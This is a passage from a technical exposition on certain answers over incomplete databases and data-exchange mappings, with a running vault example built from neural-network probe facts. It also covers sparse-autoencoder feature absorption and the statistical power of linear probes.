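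This error cannot occur if the query is true in every world of D whenever it is true on D. Gheerbrant and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when a suitable class of homomorphisms preserves the query. The class depends on what a world may contain besides the facts of D with their nulls filled in.

| Assumption | What a world may add | Queries that naive evaluation answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
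| Open world | Any facts | Positive queries |
| Weak closed world | Facts about things already in the database | Also queries with "for all", but without negation |
| Closed world | Nothing | Also guarded universal queries |

A first-order query may use "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all". The table's open-world condition is exact for first-order yes-or-no queries, because only those equivalent to positive queries are safe for naive evaluation on every incomplete database. This follows from Rossman's 2008 proof that, over finite databases, all homomorphisms preserve a first-order sentence only if it is equivalent to a positive query. The other two rows give only sufficient conditions, because the classical theorem that would make the second row exact fails for finite databases.

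If a mapping's rules and constraints never introduce nulls, every solution contains all the facts of J unchanged. A positive query with added inequalities is then safe too, because two different constants stay different in every solution. A mapping built only from global-as-view rules, with no target constraints, never introduces nulls.

A guarded universal query restricts "for all" to the things that some relation lists. An example is "Are all the diamonds in the vault?":

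∀x (Diamond(x) → InVault(x))

This is true on J, since b1 is the only listed diamond and it is in the vault. "Yes" is also the certain answer under the closed world, but not under the open world, where a solution can contain `Diamond(b2)` without `InVault(b2)`, which makes the statement false. Someone who asks this question after a theft probably wants to know about b2, and J contains no information about whether b2 is a diamond.

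The exact form of the guard matters. Suppose J also contained `Diamond(b2)`, and someone asked whether a person who took b2 took only diamonds:

∃p (Took(p, b2) ∧ ∀x (Took(p, x) → Diamond(x)))

Naive evaluation returns "yes" because ⊥1 took b2 and nothing else. But ⊥1 and ⊥2 may both be the guard, who then also took b4, which is not a listed diamond. So the answer can be wrong even under the closed world. Gheerbrant and colleagues exclude such queries by requiring "for all" to cover every variable in the guard formula, and here p falls under "there is". They also require those variables to be distinct, because a guard formula such as `Sent(x, x)` can seem to match nothing until two nulls turn out to be the same person.

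### The cost of inequalities

"Did different people take b2 and b4?" is a positive query with one inequality added:

∃p ∃q (Took(p, b2) ∧ Took(q, b4) ∧ p ≠ q)

Naive evaluation on J returns "yes" because ⊥1 and ⊥2 are different nulls, but the guard may have taken both objects. Every other universal solution also lists two different takers, because it has a homomorphism to J that sends the taker of b2 to ⊥1 and the taker of b4 to ⊥2. Fagin and colleagues give a small mapping with the same problem.

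They also give a polynomial-time procedure that finds the correct answer, provided each alternative in the query has at most one inequality. It starts by assuming that the query is false. For the example, this amounts to a new constraint:

```
Took(p, b2) ∧ Took(q, b4)  →  p = q
```

The procedure then chases J with this constraint and any existing target constraints. If the chase fails, no solution makes the query false, so "yes" is certain. If it succeeds, the result is a solution in which every alternative with an inequality is false. In that case, "yes" is certain exactly when some alternative without an inequality is true in that solution.

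In the vault, the chase replaces ⊥2 with ⊥1 and stops. The resulting solution, in which one person took both objects, is a counterexample, so it is not certain that there were two thieves. If the machine state also showed p1 holding b2 and p2 holding b4, the chase would fail because it would have to make p1 equal to p2, and the answer "yes" would be certain.

Fagin and colleagues prove that such a query, even with a single inequality, cannot always be rewritten once as another first-order query for an ordinary database engine to evaluate on the result of the chase. Their proof compares two databases, each containing two long rings of linked values and two constants, c and d. The constants are attached to distant points on the same ring in one database and to different rings in the other.

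If we assume that the query is false, the chase replaces the nulls around the first ring with c, one after another. If d is attached to the same ring, the chase has to make c equal to d, so it fails and the query is certain. If d is attached to the other ring, the chase never has to make them equal, and the query is not certain. Any fixed first-order query depends only on patterns of limited size, so it gives the same answer for both databases when the rings are long enough.

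A second inequality complicates the problem more than the first. The query "Did anyone other than p1 and p2 take something?" contains the conditions p ≠ p1 and p ≠ p2. If the answer is "no", every taker must be p1 or p2, so the chase must split into two branches for each unknown taker. With n unknown takers there may be 2ⁿ combinations, and another part of the query can make the choices depend on one another.

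Fagin and colleagues prove that finding the certain answers is coNP-complete for unions of conjunctive queries with at most two inequalities in each alternative. In a coNP problem, a single counterexample shows that an answer is not certain, and checking it is quick. For the hardest problems in this class, such as this one, nobody knows an efficient method for showing that there is no counterexample, and no such method exists unless P = NP.

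The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, in which each variable must be true or false and no listed group of three variables may all have the same value. The part of the query with two inequalities is false only if every unknown equals 0 or 1, which gives each variable a truth value. The other part is true if some listed group has three equal values. So the query is certain exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Fagin and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that a single conjunctive query with two inequalities can be just as hard.

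Unrestricted first-order queries are harder still. Console and colleagues report that, under the open world, there is a fixed first-order query for which no algorithm can always decide whether an answer is certain. A counterexample may contain any finite number of additional facts, so a search for one has no general stopping point. Under the closed world, a counterexample can only fill in the existing nulls, so the search always ends, but for some first-order queries the problem is coNP-complete.

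Console and colleagues state this closed-world hardness result for unions of conjunctive queries in their survey, which appears to be a mistake. Another theorem in the survey shows that naive evaluation answers those queries correctly under the closed-world assumption, and it does so in polynomial time for a fixed query. Both statements could be true only if P = NP. Gheerbrant and colleagues, citing the original 1991 work by Abiteboul and others, state the hardness result for first-order queries.

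### What the guarantee depends on

A certain answer follows logically from the machine facts, the rules and the target constraints. It requires no guesses about what the mapping leaves open, but it can be wrong if the mapping or the facts are wrong. For example, if b1 is a replica, "There is a diamond in the vault" can be certain under the mapping and still be false. None of the papers these theorems come from discusses neural networks, where any error in turning activations into facts would carry over into the certain answers.

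Adding machine facts does not correct this kind of error. Every solution for a larger set of facts is also a solution for the smaller set, so adding facts can only remove solutions. An answer that was true in all the original solutions is still true in those that remain. For example, if the predictor also represents that b1 is made of glass, recording this as another machine fact leaves `Diamond(b1)` in place. To withdraw the answer, someone has to narrow the rule for `Sig` or remove the fact that triggered it. A target constraint could expose the conflict by making the chase fail, but then there would be no solutions to query.

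Missing facts are less dangerous than false ones under the open world. If a probe misses a diamond, some true answers are no longer certain, but no false answer becomes certain. A cautious designer might therefore set a high threshold for recording a fact and accept more unanswered questions. This is not a safe choice under the closed world, where a missing fact can make a false answer certain. If a thief has taken the diamond b2 and the probe never recorded b2 as a diamond, "Are all the diamonds in the vault?" can still get a certain "yes".

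## Answers that come from the translation and not from the machine

A mapping artefact is an answer that depends on the choice of translation and not on the machine state. One can test for it by asking the same question about the same machine state, using a different translation that satisfies the same rules. If the answer changes, the machine state did not determine it.

In the earlier variant of the vault with `Holds(p1, b2)`, the chase lists either p1 alone or both p1 and ⊥1 as takers of b2. The two results agree on every positive query, but they disagree on whether someone other than a guard took b2:

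∃p (Took(p, b2) ∧ ¬Guard(p))

Naive evaluation returns "no" on the shorter result, because p1 is a guard. It returns "yes" on the longer one, because no fact lists ⊥1 as a guard. The answer depends on which rule the chase applied first.

In *Answering Queries with Negation over Existential Rules*, Ellmauthaler, Krötzsch and Mennicke (2021) show that adding a redundant fact that contains a null can cause this even without any rules. They propose evaluating such queries on the core, and prove that if a conjunctive query with negated facts is true on the core, it is true on every universal solution. In the example, the core omits `Took(⊥1, b2)`, so the answer is "no".

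The core removes artefacts that come from redundant facts, but not those that come from nulls. In the original vault, J is its own core, and the query above is true on it because J does not list ⊥1 as a guard, even though ⊥1 may be p1. A thorough test therefore also replaces nulls with constants and, under the open-world assumption, adds facts. If the answer changes even once, it is an artefact, but a few tests that leave it unchanged are only weak evidence that it is not. The test keeps the rules fixed, so it cannot detect an answer that comes from choosing the wrong mapping.

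### Three questions with "not" or "different"

The original vault has the universal solution

J = {InVault(b1), InVault(b3), Diamond(b1), Took(⊥1, b2), Took(⊥2, b4), Guard(p1)}.

| Question | Query | Naive answer on J | A change that alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What in the vault is not a diamond? | InVault(x) ∧ ¬Diamond(x) | b3 | Add `Diamond(b3)` |
| Did different people take b2 and b4? | ∃p ∃q (Took(p, b2) ∧ Took(q, b4) ∧ p ≠ q) | Yes | Replace ⊥1 and ⊥2 with p1 |
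| Which guards took nothing? | Guard(x) ∧ ¬∃y Took(x, y) | p1 | Replace ⊥1 with p1 |

Under the open world, none of these answers is certain. Under the closed world, a change may only fill in the nulls, so b3 remains the answer to the question about non-diamonds, but the other two answers are still not certain.

The answer b3 rests on a missing fact, since J simply does not list b3 as a diamond. Better evidence would be a machine fact that rules a diamond out. The right side of a rule cannot contain "not", but constraints can have the same effect:

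```
Sig(x, s4)                       →  Material(x, glass)
Diamond(x)                       →  Material(x, carbon)
Material(x, m) ∧ Material(x, n)  →  m = n
```

If the machine state contains `Sig(b3, s4)`, every solution contains `Material(b3, glass)`. No solution can also contain `Diamond(b3)`, because that would force glass to equal carbon. So b3 is now a certain answer even under the open world. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) makes a general case for recording negative facts explicitly when unstated facts may be true.

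For b2 and b4, the naive "yes" comes only from the different labels on the two nulls. A safer question is whether two different *named* people took them, because different names always refer to different people, while different nulls may not. *Query Languages for Data Exchange*, by Arenas, Barceló and Reutter, builds a query language on this idea, in which an inequality may compare only constants. J contains no takers' names, so the safer question correctly gets no "yes".

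The question about guards can mean "Which guards are not known to have taken anything?", for which p1 is the right answer, or "Which guards are known to have taken nothing?", which has no right answer yet. *Querying Data Exchange Settings Beyond Positive Queries* (Calautti, Greco and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an employee, John, whose home and work addresses are both unknown. A rule lists anyone whose two addresses coincide as working from home. John is not known to work from home, but he is not known to work elsewhere either. A reporter that answers "p1" should therefore state which reading it uses, especially if someone might clear p1 of suspicion as a result.

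### One missing value in a payments table

Ordinary databases can produce similar errors. Console and colleagues describe a bookshop with three orders, o1, o2 and o3. Customer c1 paid for o1, and customer c2 paid for o2. In SQL, the standard database query language, a search for unpaid orders returns o3, and a search for customers without a paid order returns nobody. Console and colleagues then replace the order number in c2's payment with NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value.

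| Question | SQL's answer with the NULL | Certain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders are unpaid? | None | None |
| Which customers have no paid order? | c2 | None |
| Who made a payment for o2 or for something other than o2? | c1 | c1 and c2 |

SQL returns an unsupported answer to the question about customers and misses a correct answer to the question about o2, both for the same reason. When SQL compares NULL with an order number, the result is "unknown", and SQL keeps only rows for which the condition is true. It therefore drops c2's payment from the last search, even though every order number either is o2 or is not. In the search for customers without a paid order, it finds no order that matches c2's payment and returns c2, as if this proved that c2 has no paid order.

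For unpaid orders, the empty answer is correct. Two payments cannot cover three orders, so at least one order is unpaid, but the missing number could be o2 or o3. Naive evaluation would do worse here because it would treat the null as a new order number and report both o2 and o3 as unpaid. On the question about o2, it would do better than SQL by returning both customers.

### When the open world leaves too much open

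Never drawing a conclusion from a missing fact creates the opposite problem. Hernich (2011), in *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange*, considers a mapping whose only rule copies a table:

```
R(x, y)  →  R′(x, y)
```

Suppose the source table has a single row, (a, b). The rule requires the copy to contain that row but does not forbid extra rows, so a solution may also contain `R′(a, c)`. The question "What has exactly one partner?" therefore has no certain answers, although the answer would be a if the table were copied with no extra rows.

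In an example from Calautti and colleagues, the source records that order 1 is paid and order 2 is not. One rule copies every order to the target, and another copies the paid ones to a list called `Paid`. Neither rule carries over the fact that order 2 is unpaid. Under the open-world assumption, a solution may therefore contain `Paid(2)`, so no order is certainly unpaid.

*Semantics for Non-Monotone Queries in Data Exchange and Data Integration*, a survey by Hernich, reports a more general result for mappings without target constraints. No yes-or-no question can have the certain answer "yes" for one source and "no" for another. Suppose "yes" is certain for source A, and combine a solution for A with a solution for any other source B. Extra target facts cannot violate a source-to-target rule, so the combined set is a solution for both sources. The answer in it is "yes" because it is a solution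 for A, and since it is also a solution for B, "no" cannot be certain for B. For a positive query such as "Is there a diamond in the vault?", "no" can never be certain.

One remedy is to write two-way rules, such as `Sig(x, s7) ↔ Diamond(x)`, so that anything without the signature is not a diamond. Hernich notes that researchers have given this approach almost no attention. Instead, they have kept the one-way rules and restricted which solutions count.

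### Ways to close the world

Libkin (2006), in *Data Exchange and Incomplete Information*, argues that answers should depend on the data that the rules move to the target, and not on facts that someone might add later. A closed-world solution in Libkin's sense must meet three conditions:

- Every fact and every null has a justification, which consists of a rule and a match for its left side.
- Each justification supplies only one value for each "there is" variable.
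- Every positive statement that is true in the solution follows from the source and the rules.

The largest closed-world solution is the canonical solution, which is built by applying every rule once to every match, with new nulls each time. The smallest is the core. In the vault both are J, so J is the only closed-world solution, up to the names of its nulls. Filling in its nulls in every possible way gives b3 as the certain answer to the question about non-diamonds and no certain answers to the other two questions in the table. When a mapping copies a table, the only closed-world solution is the copy, so every question gets the same answer as it would from the source. But answering first-order queries can still be as hard as it is under the closed world in general, so large databases need methods that take less computation to filter out false answers.

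Requiring each justification to supply one value can itself produce answers that come from the translation. Libkin's approach gives a certain "yes" to "Did exactly one person take b2?", although the rule `Gone(x) → ∃p Took(p, x)` allows for two thieves working together. Libkin accepts that some facts may need to stay open when one thing can be related to many others, but does not settle how to do this.

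The answers can also depend on how someone writes the rules. Suppose the machine state contains only `Holds(p1, b2)`, and the only rule is

```
Holds(p, x)  →  Took(p, x)
```

Exactly one person, p1, then took b2. Now add the rule

```
Holds(p, x)  →  ∃q Took(q, x)
```

This rule is redundant because it holds whenever the original rule does. But the canonical solution now also contains `Took(⊥, b2)`, and ⊥ may be someone else, so "exactly one" is no longer certain. Hernich objects that logically equivalent mappings should give the same answers. Another useful test for artefacts is therefore to rewrite the rules in an equivalent form and see whether the answers change.

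Libkin and Sirangelo later proposed a mixed approach, in which the rule writer marks each place on the right side of a rule as open or closed. If the first place of `Took` is open and the second is closed, b2 may have several takers, but nobody can have taken b1. Someone has to know which places to open, and Hernich also finds the approach too permissive when one unknown occurs in several facts. Suppose the only rule about takers is that, for each missing diamond, some thief took it. If the thief's places are open, a solution may add another taker who is not a thief, although the rule only introduces takers who are thieves.

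Hernich's alternative starts from minimal solutions, which stop being solutions if any fact is removed. For mappings with no target constraints, or only equality constraints, a solution counts if it contains no nulls and is a union of minimal solutions. In the vault, each minimal solution has one taker for b2 and one for b4, but a union can have any number of takers for each. It is therefore not certain that exactly one person took b2, but it is still certain that b3 is not a diamond. In the thief example, every taker is a thief. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the rule describes every way a diamond can leave.

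Because Hernich's definition depends only on the set of solutions, equivalent rules always give the same answers. But finding those answers can be coNP-hard even for a conjunctive query with one negated fact, and for some first-order queries no algorithm can find them. Queries that use only "for all" are easier. They take polynomial time if any two facts on the right side of a rule share a "there is" variable. The vault meets this condition trivially because each right side has only one fact.

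Calautti and colleagues found another problem with Libkin's approach, in the version that Hernich and Schweikardt extended to target constraints. Their example concerns employees who live in the same city, but the vault can show it too. Add the constraint

```
Took(p, x) ∧ Took(p, y)  →  SameTaker(x, y)
```

and ask whether `SameTaker(b2, b4)` is false. The closed-world solution does not contain this fact, because it does not follow from the machine state. Filling in both nulls with p1 would then violate the constraint, so the approach excludes that possibility. The result is a certain "yes, different people took them", which is the same artefact that Libkin's treatment of nulls had removed.

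Calautti and colleagues avoid this with what they call supported solutions. For each match of a rule, they choose a constant for every "there is" variable before applying the rule, and may reuse an existing constant. A supported solution contains only the facts that the rules then require. If both takers are p1, `SameTaker(b2, b4)` follows, so the artefact disappears. When the target constraints are weakly acyclic, finding the certain answers is never harder than coNP. But since each choice supplies a single value, "exactly one person took b2" becomes certain again, and the redundant rule for `Holds` can still change an answer.

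| Approach | Is b3 certainly not a diamond? | Did exactly one person certainly take b2? | Can an equivalent set of rules change an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | No | No | No |
| Libkin's closed world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed world, with takers open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hernich's unions of minimal solutions | Yes | No | No |
| Supported solutions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For positive queries, these approaches give the same answers as the open world, except Libkin's version with target constraints. The choice between them matters when a question involves absence, difference or an exact number. Hernich's approach fits the vault best, because it never turns "someone took b2" into "only one person took b2". However, all the approaches that close the world assume that the rules cover every diamond.

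### What a silent probe shows

Closing the world makes sense for a table known to be complete. In a network, concluding that b3 is not a diamond requires assuming that every diamond produces the signature s7 and that the probe records `Sig(x, s7)` whenever the network represents that signature.

A detector in a sparse autoencoder can have gaps that are hard to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One unit appeared to detect words that start with S but did not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A unit specific to "short" carried the information instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that unit, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

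Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to training, which rewards sparse autoencoders for using few active units. Since "short" always starts with S, the unit for "short" can represent both facts, and the general unit for words starting with S can stay off. In a small artificial model, the autoencoder recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

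A rule from the general unit to `StartsWithS(x)` could give many correct positive answers. But if someone closed the world and asked which words do not start with S, the answers would include "short". This can happen even when the average success rate is high. *SAEBench* (2025) describes how such a unit might activate on 95 per cent of the relevant words and fail on an arbitrary 5 per cent. In the vault, a unit for "intruder" could stay off for an intruder in a guard's uniform if another unit represented that case.

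A probe may also be too weak to support any conclusion. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies probes for demographic information in language models. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one group higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. In the opening example, a gender probe is tested on three sets of sentences using the same model. It scores 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". It scores 0.70 on a realistic collection, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute. On a hundred sentences that mention demographic attributes even less often, it scores 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

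Much of this drop is unavoidable. If seven in ten sentences in each group carry no information, both sentences are uninformative in 49 per cent of comparisons, and the probe can only guess. Under Hai and Li's model, even perfect separation of the remaining sentences would then give an AUC of only about 0.755. They also derive the smallest share of informative inputs that a test can reliably detect:

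α*(n) ≈ 2.05 (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of test inputs and s is the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. The z terms are standard normal quantiles set by the accepted false-alarm rate, δ, and miss rate, γ. With s = 1, 5 per cent false alarms and 20 per cent misses, about half the inputs must be informative if there are 100 of them, but only about 5 per cent if there are 10,000. If the informative share is smaller than required, Hai and Li say an auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

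Even a large test covers only the kind of probe it uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which, in several languages, a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

The survey on open-world knowledge bases discusses completeness assertions, a formal way to state coverage. Each one declares that a particular part of the data contains all the true facts of its kind. A designer can use such an assertion to close one predicate and leave the others open. In the vault, if tests showed that the probe reliably detects diamonds among cut stones, a designer could close `Diamond` for cut stones and leave it open for other objects. The reporter could then answer "not a diamond" for a cut stone without the signature, but only "no diamond detected" for a sealed box.

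## Approximating certain answers at a usable cost

No known method finds the certain answers quickly for every query that contains "not". Naive evaluation is fast, but it can return answers that are not certain. Database researchers have developed several compromises. Some return only certain answers but miss some of them, while others accept answers that are very probably right. Most of these methods assume a closed world, where only the values of the nulls are unknown. They can therefore handle an unidentified thief, but not a diamond that is missing from the facts.

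### Bounding the answers from both sides

Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, describe a way to rewrite a query Q as two queries, Q⁺ and Q?. Q⁺ returns only certain answers, and Q? misses no possible answer. For every database D and every valuation v, which replaces the nulls with constants,

v(Q⁺(D)) ⊆ Q(v(D)) ⊆ v(Q?(D)).

A candidate answer gets a "yes" if it is in Q⁺ and a "no" if it cannot match any row of Q?, and otherwise it remains undecided. Two rows can match if some choice of constants for their nulls makes them identical.

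The rewriting works on queries built from a few table operations. A product pairs every row of one table with every row of another, a selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, and a projection keeps some of the columns. A union merges two tables, and a difference removes the rows of one table from another. A stored table is its own Q⁺ and Q?, and products, projections and unions carry over unchanged. Only selection and difference need new rules:

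| Operation | Rule for Q⁺ | Rule for Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Select A = B | A = B | A = B, or at least one of them is a null |
| Select A ≠ B | A ≠ B, and neither is a null | A ≠ B |
| Q1 − Q2 | Rows of Q1⁺ that cannot match any row of Q2? | Rows of Q1? that are not in Q2⁺ |

The rule for difference is why both queries are built together. A row is certain to remain after a subtraction only if no row that might be subtracted could match it, so computing Q⁺ for the whole query requires Q? for the part after the minus sign.

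The query "Which guards took nothing?" uses both rules. In the original vault, J contains `Guard(p1)`, `Took(⊥1, b2)` and `Took(⊥2, b4)`. Let A be the set of guards who took something. The query computes A by pairing each guard with each `Took` fact, selecting the pairs where the guard and the taker are equal, and keeping the guard's name. It then returns Guard − A.

1. Pairing gives the rows (p1, ⊥1, b2) and (p1, ⊥2, b4).
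2. For A⁺, the selection keeps neither row, because p1 is not the same value as ⊥1 or ⊥2. A⁺ is empty.
3. For A?, the selection keeps both rows, because both takers are nulls. A? contains p1.
4. (Guard − A)⁺ is empty, because p1 matches a row of A?.
5. (Guard − A)? contains p1, because A⁺ is empty.

So p1 is a possible answer but not a certain one. If the machine state also showed p1 holding b2, J would contain `Took(p1, b2)`, and p1 would be in A⁺. Then (Guard − A)? would be empty, so it would be certain that every guard took something.

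Libkin (2016) proposed an earlier version of this approach in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*. Libkin traces SQL's false answers to subqueries, which drop "unknown" rows along with false ones, so that a "not" in the outer query counts both as true. Libkin's solution was to keep true, false and unknown separate throughout. However, the translation into table operations had to list the rows that were certainly false by building huge combinations of all the values in the database. Guagliardo and Libkin report that some queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows. Q? avoids this problem because it never lists what is false.

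### What the guarantee costs

Guagliardo and Libkin ran tests on TPC-H, a standard benchmark that models a company's customers, orders and suppliers, and added some textbook queries with "not exists". They replaced random entries with nulls. Even with only 0.5 per cent nulls, SQL returned uncertain answers for every query they tested.

They then compared the running time of Q⁺ with that of the original query, on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes with 1 to 5 per cent nulls. For half of the queries, Q⁺ was only 1 to 4 per cent slower. Some queries ran more than 1,000 times faster, because Q⁺ quickly established that there were no certain answers, while most of the original query's running time was spent on incorrect ones. The remaining queries ran at about half their original speed on 1 gigabyte and a quarter on 10 gigabytes. These queries combined several large tables inside a "not exists". The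 rewriting adds "or is null" to each comparison there, and the database system, PostgreSQL, plans such conditions badly.

The speed tests do not show how many certain answers Q⁺ misses. On small test databases, it returned every certain answer that SQL did. But Console and colleagues cite a later study in which the share of certain answers that Q⁺ found fell quickly as the number of nulls grew. A mapping that leaves much of a machine state untranslated could therefore produce very few definite answers.

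Q⁺ can miss a certain answer. For example, "Which guards took something or took nothing?" has the certain answer p1, since p1 must have done one or the other. As a table query, the question is A ∪ (Guard − A). Q⁺ evaluates the two halves separately, and A⁺ and (Guard − A)⁺ are both empty, so their union is empty too.

### Attaching a condition to each answer

Conditional tables, which Imieliński and Lipski introduced in 1984, keep this connection. Each row carries a condition on the nulls, and the row is present only when the condition holds. The table operations combine the conditions as they combine the rows:

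- A selection adds its own test to the condition.
- A product joins two conditions with "and".
- If a projection or union produces the same row more than once, "or" joins the conditions.
- A difference adds "and not" for each row that might remove the row in question.

For the three queries about guards, this gives:

| Query | Q⁺ | Q? | Condition attached to p1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: guards who took something | Empty | p1 | ⊥1 = p1 or ⊥2 = p1 |
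| Guard − A: guards who took nothing | Empty | p1 | ⊥1 ≠ p1 and ⊥2 ≠ p1 |
| A ∪ (Guard − A): either | Empty | p1 | Either of the above, so always true |

*Almost Certain Query Answering over Incomplete Relational and Graph Data* (Liu, Libkin and Ternovska, 2026) passes such conditions to Z3, a solver for logical formulas. A solver can check whether a condition is always true by looking for values that make it false. For "guards who took nothing", ⊥1 = p1 is a counterexample. The last query has no counterexample, so p1 is a certain answer.

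Liu and colleagues count a row as certain exactly when its own condition is always true. This never accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one when a row containing a null can become identical to the row being checked. *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (Feng, Huber and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a row (1, X), present if X = 1, and a row (1, 1), present if X ≠ 1, where X is a null. The row (1, 1) appears whatever X is, although neither condition is always true. An exact check has to include every row that could become identical to the one being checked. If no answer row contains a null, rows cannot become identical in this way, and the simple check is exact.

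Conditions can also become very long because their length depends on the size of the database. Console and colleagues describe four algorithms by Greco and others that limit the work by reducing conditions to true, false or unknown. The algorithm that does this after every operation gives exactly Q⁺ and Q?. It misses p1 in the last query because "unknown or not unknown" is still unknown. Another algorithm does this only at the end, so it can simplify the whole condition first. All four take polynomial time for a fixed query, but conditional tables seem to make them slower in practice.

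### One best guess with labels

A trained reporter usually gives a single answer, not a pair of bounds or a condition. The uncertainty-annotated databases of Feng, Huber and colleagues add a guarantee to a single answer. They start from one possible world, preferably the most probable, and label each row "certain" or "uncertain". A query runs in that world, and the labels carry over to its answers. The results include every certain answer, because an answer that holds in every world also holds in the chosen one. An answer labelled "certain" holds in every possible world, but one labelled "uncertain" may do so too.

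Their example uses a geocoder, a program that turns addresses into map coordinates. Two of the four addresses are ambiguous. "Grant at Ferguson" could be in Arizona or New York, so the method correctly labels the best guess, Tucson, "uncertain". The other ambiguous address has two possible positions, both in the Kingsley neighbourhood, so the answer "Kingsley" is certain, but the method still labels it "uncertain".

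The method only covers queries that don't use difference, so it cannot answer "Which guards took nothing?". Its labels also need a source of certainty. If each fact has its own independent probability, the best guess contains every fact with a probability of at least 0.5, but only facts with a probability of 1 are labeled "certain". A probe's score would rarely justify a probability of 1. Without a source of certainty, every answer is labeled "uncertain", and the method is no better than an ordinary best guess.

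### When naive answers are almost certain

Naive evaluation says that p1 took nothing, which is wrong only if ⊥1 or ⊥2 is p1. If each null were equally likely to be any of k values, independently of the other, the answer would be right with probability

(1 − 1/k)².

This is 0.81 for 10 values and 0.998 for 1,000. Libkin (2018), in *Certain Answers Meet Zero–One Laws*, proves more generally that, for any candidate answer, the share of valuations over the first k constants that make it correct tends to either 0 or 1 as k grows. Naive evaluation returns exactly the answers whose share tends to 1, which Libkin calls almost certainly true.

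The law covers every query that treats values as interchangeable, except for any finite set of constants it names. These queries include all first-order queries and many recursive ones. Finding the almost certain answers takes no longer than running the query on complete data.

SQL's answers have no such guarantee. Console and colleagues give an example with three one-column tables, R = {1}, S = {1} and T = {⊥}, and the query R − (S − T). SQL returns 1, but 1 is an answer only if ⊥ is 1, so the probability that it is an answer tends to 0. Naive evaluation correctly returns nothing.

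If target constraints only force values to be equal, as in "no object has two takers", the law still holds for answers without nulls, provided the chase applies the constraints first and does not fail. If a constraint limits a null to listed values, the law may not hold. In one of Libkin's examples, a null must be 1, 2 or 3, and two candidate answers have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Such constraints can produce any fraction between 0 and 1, and computing it can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

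The link with naive evaluation also fails under the open world. Suppose the recorded list of thieves is empty and any of k people may belong on it. Naive evaluation gives the answer "no thieves", but only one of the 2ᵏ possible lists is empty, so the probability that this answer is true tends to 0 as k grows.

### Allowing some values to be more common

Libkin's law assumes that all values are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Liu and colleagues show that the law still holds when each null has its own distribution, as long as the nulls are independent and the probability of each null's most likely value tends to 0 as the range grows. Their result covers both tables and graphs whose nodes and edges are known but whose property values may be missing.

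The proof works by showing that random values for the nulls will probably look like the new, distinct constants that naive evaluation uses. Suppose there are m nulls and c constants in the database and the query, and no null takes any single value with probability greater than M. Two things can go wrong:

- A null may equal one of the constants. The probability is at most M for each of the m·c pairs.
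- Two nulls may be equal. Whatever the first one's value, the second takes the same value with probability at most M. There are m(m − 1)/2 such pairs.

The total probability that something goes wrong is therefore at most

(m·c + m(m − 1)/2) · M.

Since m and c are fixed, this tends to 0 along with M. If nothing goes wrong, the query gives the same result as naive evaluation.

The bound also applies to a finite range of values. J has two nulls and five constants, so the bound for a query that adds no constants is 11M, which is 1.1 per cent when 1,000 values are equally likely. The actual chance that p1 took something is lower, about 0.2 per cent, because most of the coincidences the bound counts don't affect this question. For larger databases the bound can be too loose to use. With 100 nulls and 1,000 constants, M would have to be below about one in two million to keep the bound under 5 per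 cent.

Some common distributions fail the condition. In a Zipf distribution, the probability of the r-th most common value is proportional to 1/rˢ. As the number of values grows, the share of the most common value tends to 0 only if s ≤ 1. With s = 2, it stays above 60 per cent.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the law with a clinical trial that must exclude patients with diagnosis G10. Naive evaluation accepts a patient whose diagnosis code is missing. With more than 12,000 codes, the missing one is unlikely to be G10 if no code is very common. But a doctor may have ordered the pending test because they suspected G10, and G10 could then be likely for that patient however many codes exist.

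### How large the range must be

Liu and colleagues also tested naive evaluation on benchmark data. They took four database queries with negation from Guagliardo and Libkin, added a graph query, and replaced 1 to 5 per cent of the values with nulls. They kept the databases small so that Z3 could check the condition of each naive answer.

| Query | Uncertain answers with 1% nulls | Uncertain answers with 5% nulls |
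|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Q2 | 100% | 100% |
| Q3 | 0% | 0% |
| Q4 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Q5 (graph) | 36.2% | 67.9% |

An uncertain answer may still be very probable. For each of the four queries with uncertain answers, Liu and colleagues sampled 20 conditions and calculated how likely each was to hold as the range of values grew. They used uniform, Zipf (s = 0.5), normal and exponential distributions. They counted only the relevant nulls, those that remained after Z3 had simplified the condition. In typical cases, the probability passed 0.8 once there were about 20 possible values per relevant null.

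Q2 was the exception. Its conditions contained about 345 relevant nulls on average. With equally likely values, about 4.5 values per null were enough to reach 0.8. When the researchers used the Zipf distribution and gave the highest probabilities to the most damaging values, Q2 needed about 1,735 values per null.

Both figures fit a simple model in which each of n nulls must differ from one particular value. With k equally likely values, the probability that all n nulls differ from it is about e^(−n/k), which reaches 0.8 when k/n is about 4.5. Under the Zipf distribution with s = 0.5, the most common value has a probability of about 1/(2√k). If all 345 nulls must differ from that value, reaching 0.8 requires a k of about 600,000, or roughly 1,735 values per null.

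A probability of 0.8 is also a low standard for some purposes, since one answer in five may be wrong. In the same model with equally likely values, reaching 0.99 takes about 100 values per null.

### Concepts with only a few values

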